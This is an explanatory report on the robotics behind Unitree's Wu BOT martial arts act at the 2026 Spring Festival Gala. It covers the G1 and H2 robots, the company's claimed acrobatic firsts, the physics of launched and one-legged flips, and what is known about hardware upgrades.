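# Robot capabilities behind Unitree's 2026 Spring Festival Gala kung fu routine

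## What was the routine, and which robots performed it?

Wu BOT was a martial arts act in the 2026 Spring Festival Gala, the variety show that China's state broadcaster, China Media Group, airs on the eve of every Lunar New Year. On 16 February, humanoid robots from Unitree Robotics, a manufacturer in Hangzhou, eastern China, shared the gala's main stage in Beijing with students of the Tagou martial arts school from Henan province. The robots flipped, vaulted over tables, fought the students with staffs and changed formation while running. The title combines *wu* (武), Chinese for "martial", with the English "bot".

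Xinhua's *Spring festival gala highlights China's tech ambitions via robotics showcase* (2026) calls the gala the world's most-watched television event, and the newsletter writer Xiong, in *The Kung Fu of Machines*, puts its audience at roughly 700 million. Caixin's *At China’s Spring Festival Gala, Robotics Becomes Big Business* (2026) lists four Chinese robot makers in the 2026 gala, Unitree, Noetix Robotics, MagicLab and Galbot, with robots that danced, performed in comedy sketches and starred in a short film. According to Al Jazeera's *Humanoid robots perform advanced martial arts at Chinese New Year gala*, the four companies' deals with the gala were reportedly worth about 100 million yuan ($14 million). Unitree announced its participation on 26 January. Gasgoo's *Unitree Officially Announces Participation in 2026 CCTV Spring Festival Gala* (2026) notes that this was the company's third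 gala, after a robotic ox in 2021 and a folk dance by humanoids in 2025.

### The act and its cast

Deep News' *Innovations Behind the Spring Festival Gala's Robot Performers Unveiled by Founder* (2026) identifies Chi Yuhan as director of the gala's technical arts team. Chi conceived the act as a martial arts school of the future, where robots and children train together. CRI Online's *Behind the Viral Human-Robot Martial Arts Performance* (2026) reports that more than 80 students took part. One of them, an eleven-year-old surnamed Fu, compared sparring with the robots to "training with senior disciples" in an interview translated in Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026).

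Xiong observed that the performers worked on a glass floor and that the robots wore non-slip shoes. The robots opened with a group backflip. They took off together, landed at slightly different moments and were back in unison by the next move. Xiong takes this as a sign that the robots were checking one another's progress, but this cannot be confirmed from the footage because robots following a shared clock would look the same. Between the opening and the finale, the robots performed staff fights with the students and a nunchuck routine, ran over tables, somersaulted from a launching device and did a whirling sequence that Xiong likens to a gymnast's work on the pommel horse.

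The second half included drunken boxing, a style in which the fighter sways and stumbles as if drunk. During a mock duel, one robot collapsed and then sprang back to its feet. The fall looked enough like an accident that an interviewer asked Wang Xingxing, Unitree's founder and chief executive, whether it was one. Wang said it was part of the storyline (interview published in English by Cheng, *After this year's gala spectacle, where is Unitree Robotics headed?*). Chi gave CCTV News much the same account and added that the idea came from footage of a robot falling in rehearsal.

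Two robot models appeared. The G1, a child-sized humanoid, did all the group kung fu. The H2, as tall as a grown man, came on at the end of the Beijing act as the "Sword Grandmaster". According to Unitree Robotics' press release *Kung Fu Meets Spring* (2026), the H2 performed a sword routine, took the hands of a young martial artist and stepped forward for a fist-and-palm salute, the traditional kung fu greeting.

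An H2 also appeared outside Wu BOT, in Yiwu, Zhejiang province, one of the gala's four sub-venues outside Beijing. It played the Monkey King, the hero of the novel *Journey to the West*, in heavy armour and with a golden cudgel. Unitree's four-legged B2W robots carried it through the streets in place of the cloud the character traditionally rides.

### How many G1s?

Wang gave the clearest count, telling Cheng's interviewer shortly before midnight on the night of the show that the routine used 24 G1s, up from 16 robots the year before. Unitree Robotics wrote "dozens" in its release, and a company technician used the equivalent Chinese expression, literally "several tens", in an interview with Chen, Yang and Ma (2026) for *从春晚机器人展望未来智能生活*, a Global Times feature on the gala's robots. CCTV News reported more than twenty, and CRI Online reported 26.

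Wang's figure of 24 is the one to use because he ran the company that supplied the robots, he specified the model, and "more than twenty" is consistent with his number. The figure of 26 may include two H2s, one in Beijing and one in Yiwu, though neither Wang nor CRI Online gives that breakdown. Figures of 40 or 50 probably refer to different performances. *50 China's humanoid robots perform synchronized kung fu* (Ngo, 2026) describes two videos that Unitree released after the gala, the first of more than 40 G1s forming a New Year's greeting and the second of 50 G1s doing kung fu at Beijing's Temple of Heaven.

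### The two robots on paper

The figures below come from Unitree Robotics' product pages, *Unitree G1* and *Unitree H2*. Both pages list the robots' degrees of freedom, which are the independent directions in which their joints can move. A knee that only bends and straightens has one degree of freedom, and a hip that swings forward, swings sideways and rotates has three.

| | Standard G1 | Standard H2 |
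|---|---|---|
| Height | 1.32 m | 1.82 m |
| Weight with battery | about 35 kg | about 70 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 23 | 31 |
| Each leg / each arm | 6 / 5 | 6 / 7 |
| Waist / head | 1 / none | 3 / 2 |
| Strongest leg joint | 90 N·m | 360 N·m |
| Sensors for seeing surroundings | depth camera, 3D lidar | two-lens camera |
| Battery life | about 2 hours | about 3 hours |

At 1.32 metres, the G1 is about as tall as a nine-year-old, and Xiong credits the choreographers with hiding its small size by casting children opposite it. The standard G1 has no moving joints in its hands, so it could not have gripped a staff with its fingers, but the robots on stage were a different build. Bo (2026), in *宇树科技:Unitree G1涉及灵巧手、128线3D激光雷达等技术*, reports that Unitree lists dexterous hands and a 128-line lidar among their equipment. Unitree sells an educational G1 with optional hands, wrists and waist joints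 that bring it to as many as 43 degrees of freedom, but it has not said how many the gala robots had. The table is therefore a fair guide to the gala robots' size but only a rough guide to their equipment.

### What had changed since the 2025 dance

In an interview in Huanqiu's *马年春晚有何“心”意?* (2026), Yu Lei, the gala's general director, called Wu BOT the next episode of a serial that began with Yang BOT in 2025. Yu hoped that viewers would compare the two and see a year of progress in robotics.

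The film director Zhang Yimou worked with Unitree and the Xinjiang Arts Institute on Yang BOT, the 2025 routine. It was a *yangge*, a northern Chinese folk dance for festivals, and the robots wore floral vests and spun red handkerchiefs among human dancers (TechNode, 2025). When the formation changed, the robots walked to their new places. In *Humanoid robots steal show at festival gala*, a China Daily report, Wang said this slow pacing "didn't look good on stage" and that Unitree developed fast running specifically for the 2026 show (Cheng, 2026). Wang estimated that the robots now moved into position five to ten times as fast as the year before. Unitree gives their top speed as four metres per second, a little over 14 kilometres an hour. If the top speeds differ by the same factor, the 2025 robots reached 0.4 to 0.8 metres per second, well below an ordinary walking pace.

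The 2025 dancers, however, were H1s, an older Unitree humanoid released in August 2023, while the 2026 performers were much smaller G1s with new hands and sensors. Comparing the acts shows what Unitree could put on stage each year, but because the hardware and software both changed, it doesn't show how much one robot improved through better training.

Preparation began in November 2025, according to Wang and a Unitree blog post quoted in Live Science's *Humanoid robots show off creepily impressive kung-fu moves* (2026). That left a little over three months at most. Unitree and the directing team collected martial arts techniques from around the world and chose a few dozen. Wang said that choosing the moves, arranging the story and fine-tuning the actions took the most time, because everything had to fit the music and the human performers. Yu Lei, giving the broadcaster's side in an interview,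 said that when a robot came on and where it stood had to meet the demands of the show.

Unitree had earlier work to build on when it started in November. Its G1s were already doing spin kicks and somersaults in its 2025 videos. Ngo (2026), in *China’s Unitree six-foot humanoid robot shows off precise flying kicks*, describes footage the company posted on 4 January 2026 of an H2 landing flying kicks and backflips.

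### Some terms of robot control

A move usually starts as a reference motion, a recorded or designed movement stored as a series of body positions over time. Many recordings come from motion capture, which uses cameras or body-worn sensors to track how a person's limbs move. According to Notebookcheck, Unitree used LAFAN1, an open collection of human motion capture, for one of the earlier G1 kung fu videos.

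If the robot's motors simply replayed such a recording, the robot would fall. Its limbs have different lengths and weights from the performer's, and a foot that lands a centimetre off tips the body slightly, which throws the next step off a little more. In robots of this kind, a policy corrects the movement continuously. The policy is a trained neural network that turns sensor readings into joint commands many times a second. The reference motion gives the robot's target posture at each instant, and the policy's commands move the robot close to that posture while keeping it from falling.

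Engineers train a policy by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. The network starts with more or less random commands. A program scores each attempt, adding points for staying close to the reference motion and subtracting points for faults such as falling or straining a joint. After each batch of attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make commands that led to high scores more likely.

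Early attempts nearly all end in a fall, so this practice happens in simulation, where software calculates how the robot's body would move under gravity and contact with the floor. A simulated robot cannot break, and thousands of copies can practise at once. CGTN (2026) reports that for the somersaults from the launching device, Wang's team ran hundreds of millions of simulated tests and then made adjustments on real robots. That figure measures computing effort, not how often a physical G1 landed the jump.

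A single policy can control one move or many. Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026) describes OmniXtreme, a control system that the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence presented in March 2026. It uses one policy to perform dozens of difficult movements, including backflips and martial arts kicks. OmniXtreme is a public example of a system that addresses the same kind of problem as the gala routine, though it is not the software Unitree used there.

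The robot also needs information about itself and the stage. Proprioception is its sense of its own joint angles, speeds, tilt and acceleration. This is enough for keeping balance, but errors build up when a robot relies on it to judge how far it has travelled. Lidar uses laser pulses to measure the distance to surrounding surfaces, which a robot can use to work out where it is standing.

Teleoperation means that a person controls the robot's movements in real time, for example with a joystick or a motion-capture suit. Geopolitechs raised the possibility that the gala robots were teleoperated but gave no evidence that they were. Teleoperation is easy to confuse with choreography, but a robot can follow a fixed script with nobody at the controls, so Unitree's claim that the act was "fully autonomous" could still describe a scripted routine.

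### Where the facts come from

The broadcast is the best evidence of what the robots physically did. It was live, so the producers could not have picked the best of several takes. However, it shows only one run, from angles the gala's directors chose, and it doesn't show what software the robots were running.

Nearly everything else comes from Unitree. The speed of four metres per second and the flip height of over three metres are from the company's release. Unitree also published a video of the robots practising, mentioned by Stuff (2026), and its staff gave interviews. Many press reports add little to this. CGTN's description of how the robots found their positions, for instance, follows the release almost word for word, so a number that appears in several outlets was not necessarily measured more than once. CGTN and CRI Online also belong to China Media Group, which produced the gala.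 The interviews with Wang, Chi and Yu are more useful where the speakers had first-hand knowledge and little reason to embellish, such as on the scripted fall. Published research can explain how such methods work, but it cannot confirm which ones Unitree used.

Unitree has released no trial data for Wu BOT. It has not said how many full rehearsals the robots completed, how often they fell by accident, how many needed repair or whether spares were ready backstage. The closest available figure comes from CRI Online, which said the somersaults went through more than 300 iterations. That suggests a great deal of reworking, but it doesn't give a success rate without a count of successes and failures.

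## Which acrobatics did the robots perform, and were they firsts?

Unitree Robotics claimed five acrobatic world firsts for Wu BOT: continuous vaulting over tables, a launched flip more than three metres high, consecutive flips from one leg, a backflip after two steps up a wall, and a seven-and-a-half-turn Airflare (a spinning breakdancing move). CGTN repeated the list as fact and Xinhua attributed it to the company, but neither cited an independent judge. Whether these were firsts is hard to establish and depends on how narrowly each move is described.

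### What makes a flip difficult

Once a robot leaves the floor, it cannot change the path of its centre of mass, the average position of its weight. Take-off speed and gravity determine how high it rises and where it lands. Its angular momentum, the spin it gained at take-off, also stays the same. The robot can still change how fast it turns, because angular momentum equals rotation speed multiplied by moment of inertia, which is larger when the weight is further from the axis of rotation. Pulling in the arms and knees reduces the moment of inertia, so the body turns faster. Stretching out again slows the turn before landing. If the spin is 5% too slow and the robot does not correct it, a single somersault ends 18 degrees short.

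*System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (2026) recorded this effect on a jumping bicycle robot. In a front flip, the robot tucked after take-off, reached about 17 radians per second (2.7 turns a second) and extended just before impact. It had less time and room to cushion the landing than when it jumped onto a table, and it hit the ground hard.

*OmniXtreme* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Unitree's Wang Xingxing, gives a rough idea of which moves the G1 fails most often. The researchers tried 24 difficult movements 157 times on real robots and counted an attempt as a success if it ended without human intervention or a safety shutdown. The robots completed 96% of 55 flips, 93% of 30 martial arts attempts, 89% of 35 handsprings, 86% of 22 breakdance attempts and 80% of 15 attempts the paper classed as acrobatics. The last figure reflects only three failures, so the exact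 order means little, but flips were clearly not the robots' weak point.

### The launched flips

The robots took off from a custom-built launching platform for their highest jumps, Wang Xingxing said in a CCTV News interview translated by Geopolitechs. With its help, they rose two to three metres, did front and side flips and landed steadily.

Sources describe the device differently. Xinhua wrote of "catapulted" flips, Asia Business Daily's *From Drunken Boxing to Vaulting* (2026) mentions gymnastics vaulting platforms, and TechEBlog's *Unitree Robot 2026 Chinese New Year Spring Festival Gala* (2026) mentions trampolines. A trampoline mostly returns energy that the jumper's legs put in, while a catapult supplies the energy itself. Without details of the mechanism, nobody outside Unitree can work out how much of the height came from the robots' legs.

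The three-metre figure is also ambiguous. Unitree's release describes the flips as "exceeding" three metres and Live Science describes them as "approaching" it, but neither specifies which part of the robot got that high. The figure could mean that the centre of mass rose a full three metres, or that only the head of a 1.3-metre robot reached three metres, which would be a much smaller jump, with the centre of mass rising about 1.7 metres. The take-off speed is v = √(2gh), where h is the rise of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². The time in the air is 2v/g if the robot lands at the height from which it left.

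| | Centre of mass rises 3 m | Head reaches 3 m |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off speed | 7.7 m/s | 5.8 m/s |
| Time in the air | 1.6 s | 1.2 s |
| Energy needed to lift 35 kg | about 1,030 J | about 580 J |
| Average spin for one somersault | 230° per second | 305° per second |

A viewer could tell the two apart by counting frames in an uncut shot at normal speed. At 25 frames a second, the higher flight lasts about 39 frames and the lower one about 29.

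Both take-off speeds are well above the peak of 3.5 m/s that a G1 reached on its own legs while flipping off a wall in *OmniRetarget* (2025), a study of how to turn human movements into reference motions for robots. Directed straight up, that speed would raise the robot's centre of mass by only about 60 centimetres. The gala robots had upgraded motors, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the launcher supplied much of the take-off speed.

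The launcher gave the robots more time to rotate but made landing harder. With more than a second in the air, a robot needs less than one turn per second for a single somersault, whereas the G1 in *OmniRetarget* flipped in about half a second and peaked at 15 radians per second, or 2.4 turns per second. A robot lands as fast as it takes off, which is about 2.5 m/s for a half-second flight. The launched robots had roughly five to ten times as much energy to absorb, and their leg motors had to withstand it. A robot also can't correct its path in the air, so a launch two degrees off the intended direction moves the landing point by about 25 to 40 centimetres.

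Unitree gave a better demonstration of leg power six months later. Yicai's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* (2026) reports that a new humanoid jumped two metres straight from the ground in a company video, about 30 centimetres above the human record. That robot has 85-centimetre legs and took more than three months to develop, so its jump doesn't show what the gala's G1s could do.

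### Three backflips from one leg

The robots also did three backflips in a row from a single leg. CGTN and Unitree both list these flips separately from the launcher move. The Geopolitechs translation could give the impression that the launcher powered the flips, because Wang Xingxing's account of the launcher comes right after them.

An ordinary standing backflip uses both legs, but here one hip, knee and ankle have to supply all the upward speed and spin before the foot leaves the floor. Suppose a 35-kilogram robot pushes for a fifth of a second and takes off at 2.5 m/s. The floor has to push back with an average force of about 780 newtons, more than twice the robot's weight, all through one leg. The foot also tends to be off to one side of the centre of mass, so a straight push tips the robot sideways. To prevent that, the robot has to lean over the supporting leg or swing its other limbs.

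When a robot does three flips in a row, each landing is also the start of the next take-off. The robot has no time for a correcting step, so any tilt or sideways drift carries over into the next flip. If a robot completed each flip 96% of the time, as in the trials by Wang and colleagues, and failures were independent, it would complete three in a row 89% of the time. The real rate for this move was probably lower, because errors carry over and because those trials covered flips in general, not repeated flips from one leg.

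### Two steps up a wall

*Chinese Robots Can Now Run Up Walls* (Tangermann, 2026) describes several robots running up a temporary wall on the stage and flipping off it. Xinhua reports that the single-leg flips led into this wall run, while Unitree's release lists the two moves separately.

A foot can push upwards against a vertical surface only through friction, and friction depends on how hard the foot presses into the wall. Pressing into the wall also throws the robot away from it. This sets a limit on the upward speed the robot can gain:

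gain ≤ μ × (approach speed + departure speed)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction between foot and wall. For example, a robot that arrives at 3 m/s and leaves at 1 m/s, with a coefficient of 0.8, can gain at most 3.2 m/s of upward speed. Gravity reduces that gain by almost 1 m/s for every tenth of a second the robot spends on the wall.

Taking two steps doesn't raise this limit, because both steps use the same approach speed. The first step has to be gentle enough that the robot is still moving towards the wall when the second foot arrives, but the second step gives the robot a higher foothold. Wang Xingxing told Cheng's interviewer that the robot could manage only one step at first. The team thought this was too easy and worked on the move for a long time, until the robot could take two steps and jump higher.

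The G1's rigid feet also make the wall flip harder, because they have to meet the wall nearly flat, whereas a human foot flexes at the arch and keeps its grip as the body turns. *OmniRetarget* loosened its training rules to deal with this. It let the simulated robot's hands and feet stray up to 50 centimetres from the reference motion before ending an attempt, instead of the usual 25, and stopped scoring the angle of the feet. Training could then find a foot placement that suited the robot better than the human one. On the real G1, the wall flip worked in all five attempts.

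### Table vaults and the Airflare

For the table vaults and the Airflare, timing matters more than height. A vaulting robot runs at a table and touches it with its hands or feet while crossing, ideally without losing speed. A hand that lands too early slows the robot, and one that lands too late leaves the arm little to push against. The controller that Wang and colleagues tested sends 50 sets of commands a second. At 4 m/s, Unitree's stated top speed for the gala robots, a robot covers eight centimetres between sets. The robots may well have slowed down for the tables, but even at half that speed the margin is only a few centimetres.

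*Deep Whole-body Parkour* (2026), which appeared a month before the gala, shows how important these contacts are. The researchers wanted to train a G1 to vault and climb, but large collections of human motion generally lack this kind of contact with big obstacles. So they recorded expert performers on real obstacles, scanned the obstacles with a lidar-equipped tablet and aligned the scans with the recorded motion. Vaulting several tables in a row is harder still, because a robot that comes off one table crooked also approaches the next one crooked.

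In an Airflare, an upside-down dancer swings the legs in a wide circle and hops from hand to hand, briefly leaving the floor with each hop. Each turn takes two hand contacts, so seven and a half turns take about fifteen, and one arm bears the body's full weight at each landing. In Wang and colleagues' tests, adding realistic motor limits to the simulation was enough to stabilize flips but not breakdance moves. Those became stable only when the researchers also trained the policy with larger random disturbances, which helped it handle contacts that came slightly early or late.

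The move may not have been an Airflare as dancers use the term. Xiong's comparison with the pommel horse better fits the Thomas flare, a related move in which the hands take turns supporting the body while the legs circle around it, without the hop.

### The fall that was in the script

The drunken boxer's collapse was planned, inspired by a fall in rehearsal. Asia Business Daily describes the robot lying flat on the floor until the children approached. Wang Xingxing included the fall because he thought the act needed some humour.

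The robot got up with a kip-up. Lying on its back, it rolls its weight onto its shoulders, draws its legs over its head and whips them forward and down. The moving legs pull the hips and trunk off the floor, and the feet have to land under the body while it is still turning. The robot drops back onto the floor if it whips its legs too weakly and pitches forward if it whips them too hard.

Planning the fall made the recovery much easier. Engineers could choose how the robot went down and train it to rise from that pose. A robot that trips may end up on its side with an arm trapped underneath, and the scene doesn't show that the G1s could have recovered from that.

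### How new were the moves?

Humanoid robots had been doing flips for more than eight years when Wu BOT aired. The South China Morning Post dates the first backflip to 2017, when Boston Dynamics' Atlas jumped off a box and somersaulted to the ground. heise online's *EngineAI PM01* adds that this Atlas was hydraulic and later did a backflip with a twist. Atlas also performed parkour sequences, according to Robotics & Automation News (2025). In March 2024 Unitree's H1, which uses electric motors, did a standing backflip that the company claimed was the first without hydraulics, New Atlas reported.

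Smaller Chinese humanoids added more moves in 2025. EngineAI's PM01, 1.38 metres tall, did a front flip but stumbled forward a few steps afterwards. The G1 did a standing side flip in March and a kip-up days later, according to VnExpress' *China's Unitree G1 becomes world's first humanoid robot to perform kip-up*. The G1 could therefore do the drunken boxer's recovery nearly a year before the gala, and Unitree did not include it among the gala's firsts. AgiBot's Lingxi X2 did a Webster flip, a forward somersault from one leg, according to heise online's *Agibot Lingxi X2*. A G1 had also flipped off a wall by October, when RoboHorizon's *Robot Nails Wall Flip* (2025) covered the *OmniRetarget* experiment.

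Unitree's robots were not the only ones to do flips at the gala. TechNode (2026) reports that robots from Noetix did side flips and backflips during a comedy sketch, in a stage area of just 12 square metres. Any first in Wu BOT must therefore be in the details of a move.

Two of Unitree's claims are specific enough to hold up. The X2's one-legged flip went forwards, and heise online describes only one flip, whereas Unitree claims three one-legged backflips in a row. The wall flip is new because of its second step. The *OmniRetarget* robot copied a commercially available animation of a "tic-tac" backflip, a parkour term that usually means one push off a wall. None of the earlier robots described here did either of Unitree's versions, although an unpublished laboratory attempt could have come first.

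The claim "the world's first launched aerial flip" is inaccurate as worded. In 2018 Disney presented Stuntronics, a 90-pound (41-kilogram) human-shaped robot that somersaulted 60 feet (18 metres) in the air, using onboard sensors to time its tuck and the slowing of its spin. Disney's promotional page advertises a quintuple backward somersault. *Stickman* describes Stuntronics' predecessor, a launched machine of three hinged links that somersaulted and landed on its back on a foam mat.

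Unitree could plausibly make a narrower claim, that its robots performed the first launched flip in which a walking humanoid landed standing. None of these Disney robots is a counterexample. Stuntronics was a stunt figure for flying through the air, and although New Atlas reported that it could come down feet first, ABC13's *Watch Disney's new Stuntronics robots perform acrobatic tricks* describes it landing in a safety net. The gala robots had to land on their feet and continue the act.

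The table-vaulting claim is the hardest to check because "continuous freestyle table-vaulting parkour" has no agreed definition. Atlas had already run parkour courses. In *OmniRetarget*, a G1 carried a chair to a platform, stepped on it to climb up, leapt off and rolled on landing, all in one 30-second sequence. Unitree can say that neither robot vaulted several tables in a row, but its claim to a first depends on defining the feat that narrowly.

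Viewers can also count the Airflare's turns in the footage, but whether it set a record depends on which move it was and on what other teams had done in private. On the same evening, MagicLab claimed a first for its MagicBot Z1's "Thomas 360" rotation, though TechNode reports that the company limited the claim to humanoids of similar size. Three weeks later, the Beijing Municipal Government listed Thomas flares among OmniXtreme's moves, so several Chinese teams were working on this kind of spin at about the same time.

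Most of the earlier feats are known from company videos, and heise online cautions that such videos often show only successful attempts. The gala robots had a single live attempt, with several on the wall at once. That was a harder test than a filmed demonstration, but Unitree's list of firsts doesn't include it.

Other groups were soon training G1s on similar moves. By May 2026, *UniLab* (2026), a system for training robots in simulation, included a G1 wall flip among its standard tasks. In July, *Extreme-RGMT* (2026) described a single policy that a real G1 used to perform a Webster-style flip, an aerial cartwheel, a standing backflip and a kip-up.

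## What was changed in the robots' bodies?

Unitree says it gave the gala robots stronger motors, sturdier limbs and a new energy system, but it has published almost no figures for them. Live Science, which quotes a Unitree technical blog post, reports that engineers raised the power density of the core joint motors, made the limbs more robust and configured the motors for the new movements. Bo also names a second-generation system that manages energy across the whole body, in hardware and software. In its press release, Unitree mentions none of these changes and credits only the new hands and the control and localization software.

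Power density is the power a motor delivers per kilogram of its weight. It matters in a jumping robot because the legs have to lift the motors too. Engineers can raise it by getting more power from the same motor or the same power from a lighter one. Unitree has not disclosed which it did, by how much or in which joints. "Configured" is also vague. It could mean anything from a different gear ratio to a higher current limit, which needs no new parts. Unitree could run a stage robot's joints harder than the ones it sells, because its own engineers are nearby and the joints don't have to last a customer for years.

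### Why joints weaken as they speed up

An electric motor's torque, or turning force, is proportional to the current in its windings. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery's. The faster it spins, the less voltage remains to drive current through the windings, so above a certain speed the available torque falls, reaching zero at the motor's top speed.

Mechanical power is torque multiplied by rotation speed. Suppose a knee can deliver 90 N·m, Unitree's figure for the strongest leg joint of the standard G1, at up to 12 radians per second (about two turns a second), and its torque then falls steadily to zero at 24. The knee produces 1,080 watts at 12 radians per second but only 810 watts at 18, where its torque has halved to 45 N·m. The speeds are illustrative, but torque typically falls with speed in this way.

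Gears cannot get around this limit. Each joint has a reducer, a gearbox that trades speed for torque. A 10:1 reducer multiplies torque by ten and divides speed by ten, so power stays the same apart from friction losses. It also makes the motor's spinning core resist changes in speed 100 times as much when pushed from the joint, so a hard landing loads the gear teeth before the motor has time to give way.

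A jump needs the most power just before the foot leaves the floor, when the leg is extending fastest. In the one-legged backflip estimated earlier, the leg pushes with about 780 newtons and the robot takes off at 2.5 m/s. If the force holds until take-off, the leg is then delivering 1,950 watts. That is nearly twice what the example knee can produce, so the hip and ankle have to supply the rest.

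### Landing from the launcher

The launcher supplied much of the robots' take-off speed, but their legs had to absorb the impact of landing. Deep News reported a height of two to three metres, which is ambiguous, so the table below covers both a 1.7-metre and a 3-metre fall of the centre of mass.

The average force on a landing robot is

force = weight × (1 + fall height ÷ stopping distance)

The estimates assume a 35-kilogram robot that lands on both feet and stops over 30 centimetres of leg travel. They also assume that the knees do all the braking and are, on average, 15 centimetres from the line along which the floor pushes. Unitree has not published any of these values for the landings, so the results show only the scale of the problem.

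| | Ordinary half-second flip | 1.7 m fall | 3 m fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at touchdown | 2.5 m/s | 5.8 m/s | 7.7 m/s |
| Average force | 2 × weight | 7 × weight | 11 × weight |
| Time to stop | 0.24 s | 0.10 s | 0.08 s |
| Average braking power | 0.8 kW | 6.6 kW | 14.5 kW |
| Average torque in each knee | 50 N·m | 170 N·m | 280 N·m |

Landing an ordinary flip takes well under the standard G1's 90 N·m of knee torque, which fits the robot's long record of landing them. The launched flips take far more, with even the lower fall requiring nearly twice that torque. The knees would also have to fold very fast. At 5.8 m/s, a knee 15 centimetres off the line of force turns at about 38 radians per second, or six turns a second. Landing with the knees more deeply bent slows their rotation but increases the torque each one needs, so the power, the product of the two, does not change.

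So the robots either had much stronger legs than the standard G1 or spread the load. Folding at the hips, soft shoes, a landing surface that gives a little, or friction in the gears would take some of the work off the knees. A jump at the low end of the reported range, two metres, would also help. Several of these factors probably combined.

Slow electronics also reduce the distance a robot has left to stop in when it lands. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026) reports that Booster Robotics, a Beijing company, cut the system latency of its new football-playing humanoid from 10 milliseconds to 4. A robot landing at 5.8 m/s drops almost six centimetres in 10 milliseconds, which is a fifth of the assumed leg travel, and just over two centimetres in 4 milliseconds.

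### Where the braking power goes

When the floor forces a leg to fold, its motors resist by acting as generators. Some of the energy they generate heats their windings. The rest flows back through the motor drivers (the circuits that control each motor's current) into the supply line they share with the battery.

If half of the 6.6 kilowatts in the smaller fall returned as electricity at 50 volts, the battery would have to accept a surge of 66 amperes for a tenth of a second. If the battery cannot take the current fast enough, the voltage on the line rises until protective circuits switch off the drivers. The legs then lose their torque mid-landing, and the robot collapses even if its policy commanded the right movement.

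An energy management system could send the surge to the battery, to other motors that need power, or to resistors that turn it into heat. The second-generation system that Bo names plausibly does this, but Unitree has not explained what the system does or how it differs from the first. Training can also reduce the problem by teaching a policy to land in ways the motors can handle.

### Three flips on one leg

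Each launched flip ends in one very hard landing on two legs. In the three consecutive backflips, a single leg makes all three take-offs and the landings between them. A standard G1 knee, with 90 N·m of torque, could support the estimated 780 newtons of push only while it stayed within about 11 centimetres of the line of force. By the table's method, landing an ordinary flip on one leg would need about 100 N·m of knee torque.

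Heat makes repeated flips harder. A motor's torque is proportional to its current, but the heat in its windings is proportional to the square of the current, so doubling the torque quadruples the heat. If one leg does the work of two, each of its motors heats up about four times as fast. Fans and air ducts help over a whole routine or a day of rehearsals, but the pause between flips is too short for much of the heat to escape, so the motor's metal has to absorb it. Overheating can damage a motor's insulation or weaken its magnets, so the motor drivers cut the current before that happens. A robot that loses torque halfway through a take-off will under-rotate.

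The battery holds plenty of energy for this but may not deliver it fast enough. Three such take-offs use less than 1,000 joules, while even a small 100-watt-hour battery holds 360,000. But producing 1,950 watts of mechanical power at take-off would draw about 50 amperes from a 50-volt battery if the motors were 80% efficient. With an internal resistance of a tenth of an ohm, the battery's voltage would drop by 5 volts, or 10%. The motors' top speed would drop by about the same proportion, which reduces torque when the leg is moving fastest. A partly discharged battery starts from a lower voltage, so a robot could jump less well late in a routine than early on.

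### What Unitree's prospectus adds

Unitree's May 2026 draft prospectus for its public share sale describes a joint that packs the motor, reducer, driver, sensors and cooling into one housing. The reducer is a planetary type, in which small gears circle a central one, and Unitree shaped the teeth to withstand the impacts of legged movement. The company claims that its motors beat the industry average for peak torque and power density, but it gives no numbers to support the claim.

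The joint housing is sealed against dust and water, but the seal also traps heat. The prospectus lists several ways to remove it: heat-conducting mounts, internal air channels, fans and a small water-cooling system that uses a sponge. The drivers can adjust torque within milliseconds and are protected against overheating.

To protect robots when they fall, Unitree uses flexible shells, springs, motor mounts that slide on impact, and padding made of rubber, polyurethane or air cushions. It credits these with cutting peak impact forces by 30% to 50% and failures of joints and electronics by at least 30%. These are the closest published figures for the "sturdier limbs", but they describe Unitree's legged robots in general. Unitree doesn't give the drop heights, the number of tests or the original failure rate, so nobody can use the figures to estimate how often the G1s in the show broke.

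The prospectus describes a reducer for sudden overloads that looks well suited to the gala. Its gears shift slightly to share the load, and an elastic ring absorbs shock. Unitree says rigid gearing copes badly with frequent collisions. However, three months after the show, the company listed this reducer as being in trial production, so the stage robots may have carried early versions or none at all. Unitree's project to develop high-performance joints was also still under way at the end of 2025, less than seven weeks before the broadcast.

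### How much did the new hardware matter?

The prospectus attributes the G1's improvement since its launch in May 2024, including its ability to perform long martial arts sequences, mainly to successive versions of its models and algorithms. Live Science attributes more of the progress to mechanical upgrades, alongside better AI and lidar processing. Unitree's technicians told Chen, Yang and Ma that the company had upgraded algorithms, hardware and systems since the 2025 gala, but did not say how much each contributed.

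The G1 performed flips and kung fu in videos from 2025, before the gala upgrades, so the new motors were probably not essential for the kung fu forms or for single flips. They are more likely to have mattered for the launched landings and the one-legged series, where the estimates above exceed the standard joint's rating. Unitree has not published a direct test, which would run the same policies on a standard G1 and a stage G1 and compare how often each landed.

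Unitree's gala announcements also omit the figures that would show how far the stage robot differed from the one it sells: the upgraded joints' torque and top speed, the robots' finished weight, and the wear on gears and motors. Weight alone could make a difference, because thicker limbs add to the load that the motors have to lift and stop. An extra two kilograms would raise every force in the landing table by about 6%.

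The broadcast showed 24 robots finishing the routine, which is good evidence that their joints could survive one performance. Without repair records, it doesn't show that the same joints survived three months of preparation. Staff could have replaced worn joints before the show, since Unitree's joints have a quick-release coupling and the company says its fall protection keeps repairs to a matter of minutes.

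Buyers cannot assume that they are getting the same G1 that performed at the gala. Unitree has not announced whether the upgraded motors went into production, and the prospectus lists the same height and weight for the G1 as before the gala.

### The jumping robot of August 2026

Unitree's next showpiece, a humanoid nicknamed "Superman", had a new body. It jumped two metres from a standstill in a company video, and it also ran at up to 12.66 m/s, according to Yicai. Both feats need joints that remain strong at high speed. At 12.66 m/s, an 85-centimetre leg has to sweep backwards at about 15 radians per second while its foot is on the ground. A G1 running at the gala's top speed of 4 m/s on legs of roughly 60 centimetres needs less than half that rate.

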